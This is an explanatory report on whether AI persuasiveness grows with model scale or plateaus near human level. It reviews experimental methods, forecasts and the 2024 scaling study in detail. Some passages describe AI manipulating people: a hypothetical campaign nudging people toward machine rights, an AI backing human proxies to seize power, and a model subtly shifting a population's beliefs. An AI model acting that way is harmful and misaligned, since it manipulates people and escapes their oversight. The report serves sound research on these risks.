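# Does AI persuasiveness keep rising with scale, or does it level off near human ability?

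## What "rising with scale" and "human level" mean, and how persuasion is measured

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write arguments and hold conversations that change people's stated opinions, but researchers disagree about how far this ability will grow. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted in 2023 that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman in general. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) found that the largest models wrote political messages barely more convincing than those of models a tenth their size. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI systems had beaten champion debaters at changing minds in text chat. The two studies tested different models in different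 formats and compared them with different people, so a good part of the disagreement depends on what "rising with scale" and "human level" mean.

### What makes one model "larger" than another

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that produces text by predicting what comes next. Developers build one in two main stages. In pre-training, they run a huge amount of text through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce prediction errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers shape how the model behaves. They may give it good answers to imitate (supervised fine-tuning), or score its answers and reinforce the ones that score well (reinforcement learning). They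 can train the model to do better on anything they can score, including how much a conversation changes a person's views.

Scale in the strict sense means the size of a model, and there are two ways to count it. One is the number of parameters. The other is training computation, the number of arithmetic operations that pre-training takes, which comes to roughly six for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A small model that has processed a great deal of text can therefore take as much computation as a big model that has processed little. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, listed both counts for the models they tested, among them the Llama models from Meta and the Qwen models from Alibaba:

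| Model | Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Training computation (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 32 billion | 4 trillion | 7.7 × 10²³ |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 72 billion | 3 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama3-70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |

Qwen1.5-32B has four times as many parameters as Llama3-8B but took almost the same amount of computation to train. The two models with about 70 billion parameters differ nearly fivefold in computation. The shape of a graph of persuasiveness against size can therefore depend on how size is measured, and the 2024 study used parameters while the 2025 study used computation. Both figures are partly guesswork for the models people most want to know about, because companies keep the figures secret. In the 2024 study, Hackenburg and colleagues assumed 300 billion parameters for GPT-4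 and Claude 3 Opus, then checked that their result held under assumptions of a trillion and more.

People also use "scale" to mean a newer or more capable model, but a newer model isn't necessarily larger. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 took less computation to train than GPT-4.5, although it did better on useful tasks such as coding and search. Most developers had used about a hundred times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training. New post-training techniques then let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training computation, and OpenAI focused on post-training.

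General capability, meaning how well a model performs in areas such as mathematics, coding and science, is likewise no longer closely tied to size. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, when a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. So a finding that persuasiveness levels off as models gain parameters doesn't show whether it also levels off as they become more capable.

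To isolate the effect of model size, researchers must keep post-training constant. Hackenburg and colleagues did this in the 2025 study for open-weight models by training each on the same 100,000 sample conversations. Outside researchers cannot do this for closed models. For example, OpenAI's August 2024 and March 2025 releases of GPT-4o have the same estimated training compute but differ in post-training, which OpenAI has not described, so any difference in their persuasiveness is not due to scale.

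"Rising" is ambiguous too. Suppose that every tenfold increase in parameters adds 2 points of persuasion. Going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters takes 9 billion extra parameters, while going from 10 billion to 100 billion takes 90 billion for the same 2-point gain. This is a logarithmic curve, and the 2024 study fitted a curve of this shape. It looks like a plateau on an ordinary graph but has no ceiling, because each further gain just takes ten times as many extra parameters as the last. Readers can fairly call this levelling off, or steady growth for as long as developers keep multiplying the number of parameters.

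### How an experiment measures persuasion

A developer can test a model's arithmetic without involving anyone else. Persuasion takes an audience, and the standard method comes from medical trials.

In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants recruited through an online research platform first rated their agreement with a British policy stance from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned each of them to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control group. They chatted by text for two to ten turns, typically for about 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was human. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. All participants then rated the stance again.

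Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics and stubbornness, so a later difference between them comes from either the conversation or luck. The control group accounts for the drift in people's answers when they are asked the same question twice. Some have thought about it in the meantime, and some were careless the first time.

In a hypothetical study, average agreement is 40 in both groups before the chat. Afterwards, it is 52 among the people who talked to the persuader and 42 in the control group. The persuader's group moved 12 points but would have moved 2 anyway, so the persuasive effect is 10 percentage points.

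That figure is an estimate from one sample of people, and another sample would give a slightly different one. A 95% confidence interval measures this uncertainty. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true effect. When individual changes have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely numbers spread) of *s* points and each group has *n* people, the interval extends about 1.96 × *s* × √(2/*n*) on either side of the estimate. With *s* at 25 points and 1,000 people in each group, the interval around the invented 10-point estimate runs from 7.8 to 12.2. With 40 people in each group, it runs from −1 to 21, so the experiment cannot rule out that the persuader had no effect.

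This matters a good deal for arguments about plateaus, which depend on small differences between persuaders. By the same formula, measuring the difference between two models to within 1 point takes about 4,800 people per model. The 2024 study had 25,982 participants for 24 models, a human group and a control group, or about a thousand per group on average. A curve through all 24 models is more reliable than a comparison of any two. A finding of "no significant difference" also doesn't show that there is no difference. When Hackenburg and colleagues coached elite debaters for their second round against the AI, the debaters' effect rose by 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so coaching may have had no effect or may have added 2 points.

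Not every experiment has all of these steps. In the 2024 study, participants read a single message of 150 to 250 words, or no message, and gave their opinion only at the end. This design is sound because random assignment had already made the groups comparable. Asking for opinions beforehand as well would mainly make the estimate more precise.

The units vary more and cause more confusion. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) asked Americans for their agreement on a five-point scale, then converted the answers to yes or no, counting any degree of support as a yes and indifference as a no. Conversations with AI raised support for lower college fees for immigrants without legal status by 20.3 percentage points over a control group that watched an unrelated video. Here a point means one more supporter per hundred people.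 On a 0–100 agreement scale, a point means a one-unit change in average agreement. Someone who moves from 45 to 55 on that scale may count as a new supporter on the yes/no measure, but someone who moves from 10 to 40, three times as far, does not.

Other researchers report effects in standard deviations, which allow a rough comparison across scales. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a single conversation openly aimed at changing people's minds moved their views by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points on a five-point scale. The distance from 1 to 5 is four points, so this is equivalent to about 12 points on a 0-to-100 scale.

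Effects also depend on which participants the researchers include. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, persuasive conversations moved participants by 9.4 points on average, and those who disagreed at the start by 15.2. Some experiments include everyone, while others always argue against the participant's existing view, so comparing their results can make a model look 50% more persuasive even if the model hasn't changed.

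### Which human?

"Human level" also depends on which humans are used for comparison. In the 2026 experiments, workers from the online platform, who earned £12 an hour with a £10 bonus for the best tenth, moved people 4.7 points. Professional canvassers from a fundraising firm moved them 6.9 points. Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition moved them 8.3 points, after about eight hours of paid research and with prizes of up to £1,000. A model with an effect of 6 points would be superhuman compared with the online workers but below human level compared with the canvassers or debaters.

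How persuasive people are depends on their motivation as well as their skill. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, point out that many earlier comparisons gave the human persuaders little reason to try, which may have made people look worse at persuasion than they are. An AI that only matches unmotivated people may therefore still fall short of human ability.

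AI has also been compared with written messages and campaign advertisements. Researchers wrote the human texts in the 2024 study, whereas Tappin, Tsakiris and colleagues (2025) set GPT-4 against persuasion experts and found that its messages rivalled theirs and did better on some issues. Chen and colleagues used a campaign advertisement, a video of 30 to 60 seconds. On their yes/no measure, the advertisement raised support for the immigration policy by 13.5 percentage points, compared with 20.3 for the AI. This is the right comparison for anyone running or worrying about an election, because it tests AI against what campaigns already do. It is a poor test of who argues better, because the video was short and could not reply, while the chatbot wrote a median of 614 words in response to what the participant had written.

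OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the safety document for its o1 model, measures persuasion differently. Human raters judged which of two arguments was more persuasive, whether or not either one changed anyone's opinion. OpenAI placed its models at roughly the 80th to 90th percentile of human responses. It reserved "clear superhuman performance" for anything above the 95th, so a model could qualify even if 3% of human responses were more persuasive than its own.

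Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, a post for the research organisation Forethought, sets a much higher bar and proposes four rough tiers. The lowest is the median human. The second is the median professional at work, such as a salesperson making sales or a diplomat negotiating. The third is peak human ability, with examples including Henry Kissinger at diplomacy and Bill Clinton in face-to-face political conversation. The fourth is superhuman persuasion, which means being meaningfully better than such people in several important respects.

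In October 2026, Linch's best guess was that AI's persuasive ability fell between that of the median human and the median professional, even though AI had beaten champion debaters in experiments Linch knew well. Linch counts almost any way of steering people as persuasion, including building relationships, capturing attention, shifting a whole public and deceiving, and gives more weight to the modest effects seen in the world than to laboratory contests. Linch acknowledges that the estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement. Its difference from the debate results shows why "superhuman persuasion" means little without a specified task and human comparison group.

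### Three claims inside "saturation"

Those who think persuasion is levelling off often say that it has saturated. The word can stand for three claims, which need different evidence.

Leveling off may mean that a model ten times larger, but of the same kind and trained the same way, is hardly more persuasive. Researchers test this by varying model size and keeping everything else fixed, as the 2024 study did for single written messages.

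Comparing models of different sizes cannot support the broader claim that no method adds much persuasiveness, including special post-training, better instructions, live conversation and methods nobody has thought of yet. Hackenburg and colleagues noted in 2024 that they had not tried to train their models to persuade, and that models with such training could have a higher ceiling than the one they estimated.

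Or it may mean that the listeners are the limit, and that people will not move further whoever is talking. In the 2025 study Hackenburg and colleagues mention influential theories of communication on which human persuadability has "hard psychological limits". The argument has some force, since people resist when they sense that someone is working on them, and a conversation is a noisier thing to master than a chess game. Showing it would take many unlike persuaders, human and machine, all stalling at the same height, on a scale that still left the audience room to move. (Whether the scales do leave room is a separate problem, about the measures.)

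Evidence for one of these claims is usually not evidence for the others. If a new training method makes a model of the same size more persuasive, the claim about methods is wrong, but the claim about size may still be right. If every known method stops producing gains, the cause may be the audience or a weakness the methods share. The only safe inference is that if listeners cannot be persuaded any further, neither larger models nor better methods can persuade them more. Even then, the limit would be established only for the experiment's setting. People who have changed their minds as much as they will in a 14-minute chat with a stranger might be persuaded further over months, or by someone they trust.

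## The prediction that persuasion would come first

Sam Altman made his prediction in a single sentence on X on 25 October 2023, quoted in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026). He expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion" well before it had superhuman general intelligence, and thought this might lead to some very strange outcomes.

The post predicts an order but gives no dates. It would be right if AI out-persuaded everyone in 2030 and surpassed people at everything else in 2035, but wrong if both happened in the same month, however persuasive AI had become. It also doesn't specify a task or a human opponent, and readers at the time assumed different ones. *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop* (Lee, 2023) collected reactions for Fox News. Phil Siegel, who founded a centre that simulates responses to threats, thought some AI had already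 reached that point because it could convince people that its wrong conclusions were right, though he added that human experts often do this too. Aiden Buzzetti, the president of a political group, saw no sign of it yet, since ChatGPT still made up books and articles.

Altman's post implies that the ceiling on persuasion is higher than the best human persuaders can reach, since AI could not outperform them unless listeners could be persuaded further. A forecast of human-level persuasion would not require this.

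### Why it might come early

Two essays on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, had already argued that AI persuasion would advance early. The earlier one, Daniel Kokotajlo's *Persuasion Tools* (2020), describes six kinds of tool. Besides chatbots, they include software that works out which messages succeed with which groups, feeds that choose people's news, coaching programs that tell a human persuader what to say next, and drugs that make people suggestible.

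Kokotajlo's main argument is that some ways of persuading people work only after a great deal of tuning to the listener. No salesperson has enough conversations to do that tuning, but software with records of millions of conversations might. In Kokotajlo's invented example, the software finds that a certain challenge about machine consciousness flusters 90% of people in some demographic group. If it then sympathises and changes the subject, half of them go along with an argument for machine rights a week later, compared with a tenth otherwise. Such software would also learn faster than past propagandists, who had to guess what was working from late and incomplete evidence while the public learned to recognise their methods.

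Kokotajlo expected gradual progress, with defences improving alongside, and doubted that persuasion tools would improve massively. He still thought small gains were worth worrying about, because a coach that made requests 30% more likely to succeed would be a big deal. His forecast of better persuasion tools before general AI is much weaker than Altman's.

Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), which draws heavily on ideas from Carl Shulman, is more specific about how a developer might build a persuasive model. The developer would start by training the model to imitate human writing. Barnes guessed that most successful persuasion consists of fairly standard tactics, rhetorical flourish, and a show of empathy and shared identity, which a language model can learn from that writing. Careful, consistent argument, which models did poorly at the time, might matter less.

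The next step is to train on results. A company can show different versions of an advertisement to different users and keep the one that works, or it can pay people to chat with its model and then report their opinions. Barnes calculated that $100 million would pay for five million hours of these chats at $20 an hour, or 30 million ten-minute chats. One person chatting for 2,000 hours a year would need 2,500 years to have that many.

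Barnes also thought that persuasion needs little long-range planning. An AI that runs a company must take thousands of actions over months before anyone knows whether they worked, and the training algorithm must then identify which actions produced the result. A persuasive chat lasts minutes or hours. Even if the reward depends on what the listener thinks several days later, the chain from action to result is short. Barnes could therefore imagine several years in which AI persuaded people very well but could not yet plan over long periods.

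Barnes did not think this likely, though. The essay gives odds that each of three systems would become possible at least a year before long-range strategic planning, given about $100 million of effort on top of ordinary progress:

| System | What it would have to do | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuader | After one conversation of any length, have an even chance that a person who knows it may be lying trusts it above other sources for the next few days | 15% |
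| Companion | After some months, have an even chance of an emotional bond, and as much influence on opinions as a charismatic, opinionated partner | 30% |
| Assistant | Be so reliable on everyday matters that, with even odds, the person also relies on it where they cannot check the answer | 30% |

Barnes called these "very made-up numbers", but they still show how the forecast was structured. The companion only has to match a charismatic human, and Barnes gave it less than a 50% chance of arriving a year before general AI. This was partly because general AI might follow so quickly that a period with only persuasive AI would hardly matter.

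### Why it might come late

Barnes's essay gives much of the opposing case, and the comments on a later LessWrong post, *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, add to it. One commenter guessed that superhuman mathematics and programming would arrive long before superhuman persuasion, reasoning that the ability to persuade has long affected people's chances of having children, so humans have presumably evolved to be good at it, without similar selection for mathematical ability. Barnes applied the same reasoning to listeners, arguing that people who were easy to manipulate would have lost out, so few easy tricks should still work.

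The evolutionary argument gives some reason to think that people are good at persuasion for an animal with one lifetime of conversations to learn from, but it doesn't show how close they are to the best possible persuader. Kokotajlo's point about data was that nobody has had millions of conversations. The commenter was also unsure, because language models could already write good oral arguments for the US Supreme Court and good replies on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Someone replied that the forum's users expect reasoned debate to move them, so success there may be weak evidence of raw persuasive power.

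The difference in feedback is a stronger reason to expect mathematics and programming to come first. A computer can check a formal proof or run a program in seconds, for almost nothing, and get the same result every time. A model learning to persuade has to wait for a person to respond, and people's responses are noisy. Comparing two versions of a model to within 1 point takes about 4,800 people per version, so Barnes's 30 million chats would be enough for about 3,100 comparisons if nobody took part twice. Reinforcement learning can use noisy results without a precise comparison at every step, so a developer could get more out of the chats than this figure implies, but would still have to hire people, which 30 million proof checks would not require.

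People's answers right after a chat may also be the wrong measure of persuasion. Barnes noted that these answers don't always reflect what people believe, and that it's harder to collect data on whether they still believe it later or act on it. A model trained on immediate answers could become very good at getting people to agree politely without changing their minds. Follow-up surveys would help, but they would make feedback slower.

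Listeners' interests may also limit persuasion. One commenter under *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* described persuasion as finding out what people want and then arguing that agreeing will get them more of it. A program that could simulate a listener accurately could try arguments until one worked, but if persuasion is only this, the argument gets harder to make when agreeing is plainly bad for the listener. Another commenter thought this account too simple. Charles Manson, the cult leader, seems to have changed what his followers wanted, with drugs and power games as well as words, and the same words have a different effect coming from a big, frightening man than from a small child. A program that only writes text would be at a disadvantage here, though other commenters pointed out that AI can already produce sound and video, or recruit a charismatic person to speak for it.

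The post grew out of an argument with a friend, who held that there is a mostly "efficient market for power". People already compete so hard for influence, the friend argued, that few easy ways to gain it remain, and society notices new tricks and pushes back. The author answered that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon took over countries anyway, and suggested that an AI could back several human proxies and drop those who failed. The historical cases are some evidence that the market isn't perfectly efficient. But the argument doesn't support Altman's prediction that persuasion would come first, because the AI the author has in mind is already superintelligent.

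Tadepalli argues that experiments test persuasion in its easiest form, because participants have agreed to read or talk, whereas a canvasser first has to get people's attention. The need to get attention limits what AI persuasion can do in the world, but it is mostly compatible with Altman's prediction. His post says "capable", and a system might be capable of persuading anyone who listens better than a human could, even if most people ignore it.

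Before 2021, some evidence also suggested that people are hard to persuade. Barnes cites small effects from political canvassing, measured propaganda effects of about 1 to 2 percentage points of the vote, and a finding that only about 5% of Americans switched between the two main parties' sides from 2011 to 2017. But most of the campaigns behind these numbers spent very little time on each person. There are too few human persuaders to spend months on every voter, and Barnes thought an AI companion might be more like a spouse than a canvasser.

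### What experiments could test, and what people knew in 2023

Researchers can test several of these premises. To see whether training on results works, they can train one copy of a model on how much people changed their views, leave another copy unchanged, and randomly assign people to argue with one or the other. They can ask the same people again weeks later to see whether a few minutes of conversation are enough for a lasting change. To see whether persuasion can exceed human level, they can give AI and the best available human persuaders the same task.

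Testing the argument about attention requires an experiment in which people can ignore the persuader and researchers include those who do in the results. If 2% of the people a chatbot contacts reply, and it moves them by 10 points, its average effect on everyone it contacted is 0.2 points. A laboratory study of willing participants might report an effect close to 10 points.

Nobody can test in this way whether persuasion would come first, because that depends on how fast the rest of AI improves. Experiments can test the evolutionary argument only through its consequences. Barnes inferred from it that short conversations with people we have no reason to trust shouldn't easily change important actions, so the experiments would have to measure behaviour, such as giving money, as well as opinions.

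When Altman posted, the broadest evidence was *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang, 2023), a meta-analysis that combined the results of 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants. It found AI about as persuasive as humans overall. AI was worse at changing what people intended to do, but there was no significant difference in its effect on perceptions, attitudes or actual behaviour.

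The article defined AI broadly, including chatbots, smart speakers, robot journalists, recommendation systems and AI doctors, according to CityU, Huang's university in Hong Kong. It came out in August 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT, so it can have included few experiments with modern language models. Some of its results may also reflect people's attitudes to machines more than the machines' arguments. AI influenced behaviour more than humans did when communication ran one way, but not when people could interact with it. CityU attributes this to people assuming that machines are accurate and objective, an impression that may fade with use.

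The average of "about human level" summarized past results fairly but was compatible with almost any forecast, because it combined systems that had little in common and did not show whether larger language models persuaded better than smaller ones. Altman's prediction and the doubts about it both rested on general reasoning.

### How the forecasts have moved

By October 2025 Altman was describing a somewhat different worry. He told the economist Tyler Cowen, in the *Conversations with Tyler* episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), that AI models might "accidentally take over the world". If everyone talks to one model that keeps learning from those conversations, he said, it might subtly convince people of something without anyone, including the model, intending it. Cowen replied that as a professor he finds people "pretty hard to persuade", and Altman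 answered, "I hope you're right."

AI would need much less skill for this version to come true than for the 2023 prediction. Altman said in the same conversation that a tenth of the world would use ChatGPT that week, and a slight push in one direction on that many people could matter even if no single conversation was as persuasive as a good canvasser. Barnes had similarly said in 2021 that AI could have a very large effect on opinion without superhuman persuasion if people spent enough time with it. Cowen's experience in the classroom is a better objection to the first prediction than to the second. Accidental persuasion is also much harder to test, because a study has to detect small changes over a long time and may have no unexposed group left for comparison.

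In an October 2026 post that Tadepalli also reproduces, Elon Musk predicts that many people will fall for "super persuasive super intelligences". The systems he describes are already superintelligent, so this is no longer a prediction that persuasion comes first.

The most explicit change of mind is in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, December 2026). Linch still thinks AI is reasonably likely to go well beyond the best human persuaders in the near future. But in a note added at the top after writing most of the article, Linch says superhuman persuasion now seems "somewhat less likely" to come before fully automated AI research, meaning AI that develops better AI without human researchers.

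Linch changed position mainly because of news about AI research, starting with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the assessment moved many forecasters towards earlier dates. Earlier in the year, the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo runs, had already brought forward his median date for AI that could replace a leading developer's software engineers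 from late 2029 to mid-2028.

None of this is evidence that persuasion has levelled off. Linch's order changed because the other capability began improving faster, and AI has still beaten champion debaters in text chat, which fits Altman's order for one narrow task. The METR estimate does fit the argument about feedback, since Lorica notes that much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. It is uncertain whether such progress carries over to tasks without clear answers. Tadepalli regards persuasion as a rare chance to find out, because people can compare AI's effects in experiments with what happens in elections and on social media.

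## 2024: larger models write barely more persuasive messages

In April 2024, about six months after Altman's post, Anthropic published results that seemed to fit the prediction. In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, Durmus, Lovitt and colleagues had five of Anthropic's Claude models write arguments of about 250 words on 28 topics, such as ethical guidelines for space exploration, on which they expected few people to have fixed views. People wrote competing arguments, and the most persuasive author received a bonus. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it and rated it again. The study had 3,832 participants.

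Each newer generation of models persuaded readers more. Among the small models, Claude 3 Haiku outscored Claude Instant 1.2. Among the large ones, Claude 3 Opus outscored Claude 2, which outscored Claude 1.3. The human arguments still scored highest, but their lead over Opus was not statistically significant. The trend suggested that models would soon pass the human level, and Tom's Guide's *Claude 3 AI is almost as good as a human at persuading* predicted that the next generation would be better than humans.

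Two small models and three large ones are weak evidence for a trend. Anthropic also described persuasiveness as rising "as models get larger and more capable", but its data cannot separate the effect of size from that of capability. Between generations, a developer may change the training text, training methods and post-training as well as the size, and Anthropic does not publish its models' sizes.

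Newer models soon stopped getting larger. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated from speeds and prices that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters, compared with 1.8 trillion for the original GPT-4. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, outscored the original GPT-4 across a range of benchmarks. A rising trend across generations can therefore continue while models shrink.

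### How to vary size and little else

In April and May 2024, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the experiment that directly tested the effect of model size. They released it as a preprint that June and published the final version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025 as *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*.

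They tested 24 models, 22 of which were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and retrain them. These 22 had between 70 million and 72 billion parameters and came from five families: Pythia, Qwen1.5, Llama 2, Yi and Falcon. A family is a set of models that one developer releases in several sizes, usually with a similar design and similar training text, so comparing the Qwen1.5 models with half a billion and 72 billion parameters comes close to changing size alone.

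Differences in post-training could still have distorted the comparison. A model that has only been pre-trained just continues text, so it may respond to a request for an argument with more requests. Developers fix this by training models to follow instructions, but their methods differ and few disclose the details. The researchers therefore started from the untuned version of every open model and trained each on the same 10,000 examples of instructions with good answers. They first removed examples in which the answer was a refusal. The training taught the models to follow instructions in general and did not target persuasion.

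In a pilot with 2,325 people, the researchers tested whether the choice of training examples affected persuasiveness. They trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, each on a different public collection, and compared them with Meta's own tuned version. They found no significant difference, although a pilot of this size could easily miss a gap of 2 or 3 points.

They could not retrain the other two models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, which were among the most capable available, so these wrote their messages with the post-training OpenAI and Anthropic had given them. The main analysis counts each as having 300 billion parameters, a cautious lower bound.

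The models wrote 720 messages of about 200 words each, with every model writing three on each of ten American policy stances. These included abolishing the electoral college, allowing assisted suicide for the terminally ill and requiring people to work to receive Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. For comparison, the researchers used ten human messages, one per issue, that had proved persuasive in an earlier experiment.

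Software then assigned each of 25,982 American adults to one issue. Three quarters read an AI message, a twentieth read the human one and a fifth read no message. Everyone then answered four questions about the stance on a 0–100 scale.

The software assigned equal numbers of readers to four size classes of models. The smallest class contained 14 models and the two largest classes contained two each, so GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus had roughly 2,400 readers each, while each model in the smallest class had about 350.

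### What the logarithmic curve implies

Before collecting the data, the researchers had committed to fitting this relation:

effect = *a* + *b* × (ln *N* − *m*)

Here *N* is the number of parameters, ln is the natural logarithm and *m* is the average of ln *N* across the 24 models. They estimated *a*, the effect of a model of average size, at 5.77 percentage points on the agreement scale, with a 95% interval from 4.07 to 7.48. The slope *b* was 1.26, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.87. Larger models were therefore more persuasive, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

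The article gives the average size as 37.9 billion parameters, which is the ordinary mean of the 24 sizes. The mean of their logarithms corresponds to a much smaller model, with about 6 billion. This affects how high the curve sits at any given size but not its steepness, because *m* cancels out when one compares two models:

difference in effect = *b* × ln(*N*₂ / *N*₁)

Each tenfold increase in model size adds 2.9 points (1.26 × ln 10), with an interval of 1.5 to 4.3. Doubling the size adds 0.9 points. To gain 10 points from size alone, a developer would need a model about 2,800 times larger, which means going from 300 billion parameters to about 840 trillion.

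These are steeply diminishing returns, but 2.9 points is half the effect of an average model in the experiment. The fitted curve rises by 4.7 points between 7 billion and 300 billion parameters. This rise is hard to reconcile with the 2024 preprint's statement that frontier models were "barely more persuasive" than models a tenth of their size or smaller.

The preprint's wording fits direct comparisons between models better. Neither GPT-4 Turbo nor Claude 3 Opus was significantly more persuasive than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen1.5-7B, and no model was significantly more persuasive than the human messages. But only about 350 people read anything by Qwen1.5-7B. If their answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, the interval around its difference from Opus would extend nearly 3 points each way, even before allowing for some messages happening to be more persuasive than others. With 14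 small models in the experiment, one of them could also do unusually well by chance. The curve through all the models shows a modest advantage for larger ones. In the published abstract, frontier models are "only slightly more persuasive".

The relation held up when Hackenburg and colleagues allowed for differences between model families or dropped the smallest model, whose messages were often incoherent. The slope varied across the ten issues with a standard deviation of 0.87, so size probably mattered very little on some and more than twice as much as average on others. Messages on affirmative action had small effects and larger models gained little, while both the effects and the gains from size were larger on privatising veterans' healthcare. Larger models may gain more on some issues partly because readers are easier to persuade on them. If readers move twice as far on one issue as on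 another whoever writes the message, the gap between a good and a bad writer will probably double too.

### Whether the curve has a ceiling

A logarithmic curve never stops rising, so the "log scaling law" in the preprint's title could not support the "imminent ceiling" in its text on its own. The published article adds a comparison of five curves, which the researchers had not planned in advance. Two of them, the logistic and the log-logistic, are S-shaped and flatten towards a limit.

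The researchers scored the curves in three ways. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) measure how closely a curve follows the data, with a penalty for each adjustable number. The BIC penalty is heavier than the AIC penalty in a large sample. For the third score, they left out one language model at a time, fitted the curve to the rest and measured how badly it predicted the missing one. Lower is better on all three, and the first two columns below show how far each curve's AIC and BIC are above the lowest.

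| Curve | AIC | BIC | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic | 0 | 0 | 1.40 |
| Logistic | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.39 |
| Logarithmic | 9.4 | 1.5 | 1.47 |
| Power law | 11.3 | 3.5 | 1.51 |
| Saturating growth | 95.4 | 87.6 | 3.17 |

The log-logistic curve leads by a clear margin on AIC, but on BIC it leads the logarithmic curve by only 1.5. Four of the five curves also predict a model left out of the fit about equally well. The data favour a curve that flattens but do not rule out one that keeps rising.

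The choice of curve greatly changes the predictions for models larger than those tested. On the log-logistic curve, a model with 3 trillion parameters would gain less than 1 point over one with 300 billion, and a model with 30 trillion would gain 1.25 points. The original logarithmic curve predicts gains of 2.9 and 5.8 points for the same two models. The researchers calculated that a power law, which has no upper limit, could add as much as 5 points, and noted that the difference between 1 and 5 points can be highly consequential in politics.

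The evidence is also thinnest where the curve is supposed to flatten. The largest open model had 72 billion parameters, so everything above that depends on GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Thousands of people read these two models' messages, so the estimates of their persuasive effects are fairly precise, but nobody outside the companies knew the models' sizes. If both had 1.7 trillion parameters, as unconfirmed reports suggested for GPT-4, their results would sit much further to the right on the graph and the curve would flatten more sharply. The S-shaped curves would then fit better still, and the AIC gap between the log-logistic curve and its rivals without an S shape would grow to between 15 and 25.

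Post-training is harder to allow for. If OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models to be less persuasive, the curve would look flatter than it should. Hackenburg and colleagues thought this unlikely, because such training would probably damage other kinds of writing and because both models wrote every message requested. But a model could write every message without being as persuasive as it could be. Post-training could also make the curve look too steep. If the companies' post-training made their models better writers than training on 10,000 public examples would have, some of the apparent gain from size would be due to post-training. The pilot found no such advantage for Meta's post-training, but it tested only one small model.

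### Why the larger models did better

The researchers then looked for what made larger models more persuasive. They measured each message's length, variety of vocabulary, readability, and amount of moral and emotional language. They also gave each message one point for each basic requirement it met: mostly correct English, the right topic, and an argument for the assigned side. They called the total, from 0 to 3, task completion. Two of the researchers scored 200 messages by hand and agreed on 96.8% of the judgements. GPT-4's scores matched the human scores 96% of the time, so the researchers used it to score the whole set.

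Only task completion predicted how persuasive a model was. Models that averaged 2 or less on task completion had no estimated persuasive effect, and persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. Larger models scored higher, and GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus had perfect scores. When the researchers adjusted for task completion (roughly, comparing models of different sizes with the same score), the slope for size shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant.

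Bocconi University, where co-author Paul Röttger works, said that the relationship between size and persuasiveness "disappeared". That is a fair description of the adjusted numbers, but it could suggest that size makes no difference. If rain causes car crashes only by making roads slippery, adjusting for slippery roads removes the connection between rain and crashes, but a wetter year will still have more crashes. In the same way, if extra parameters help a model write coherent English and it persuades more people as a result, size has made it more persuasive.

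The preprint used the adjustment to support a narrower argument. If larger models are more persuasive only because they complete the task better, and the best models already complete it perfectly, then making those models larger will not make them more persuasive. The conclusion follows if size helps only through task completion, but the adjustment is weak evidence that it does.

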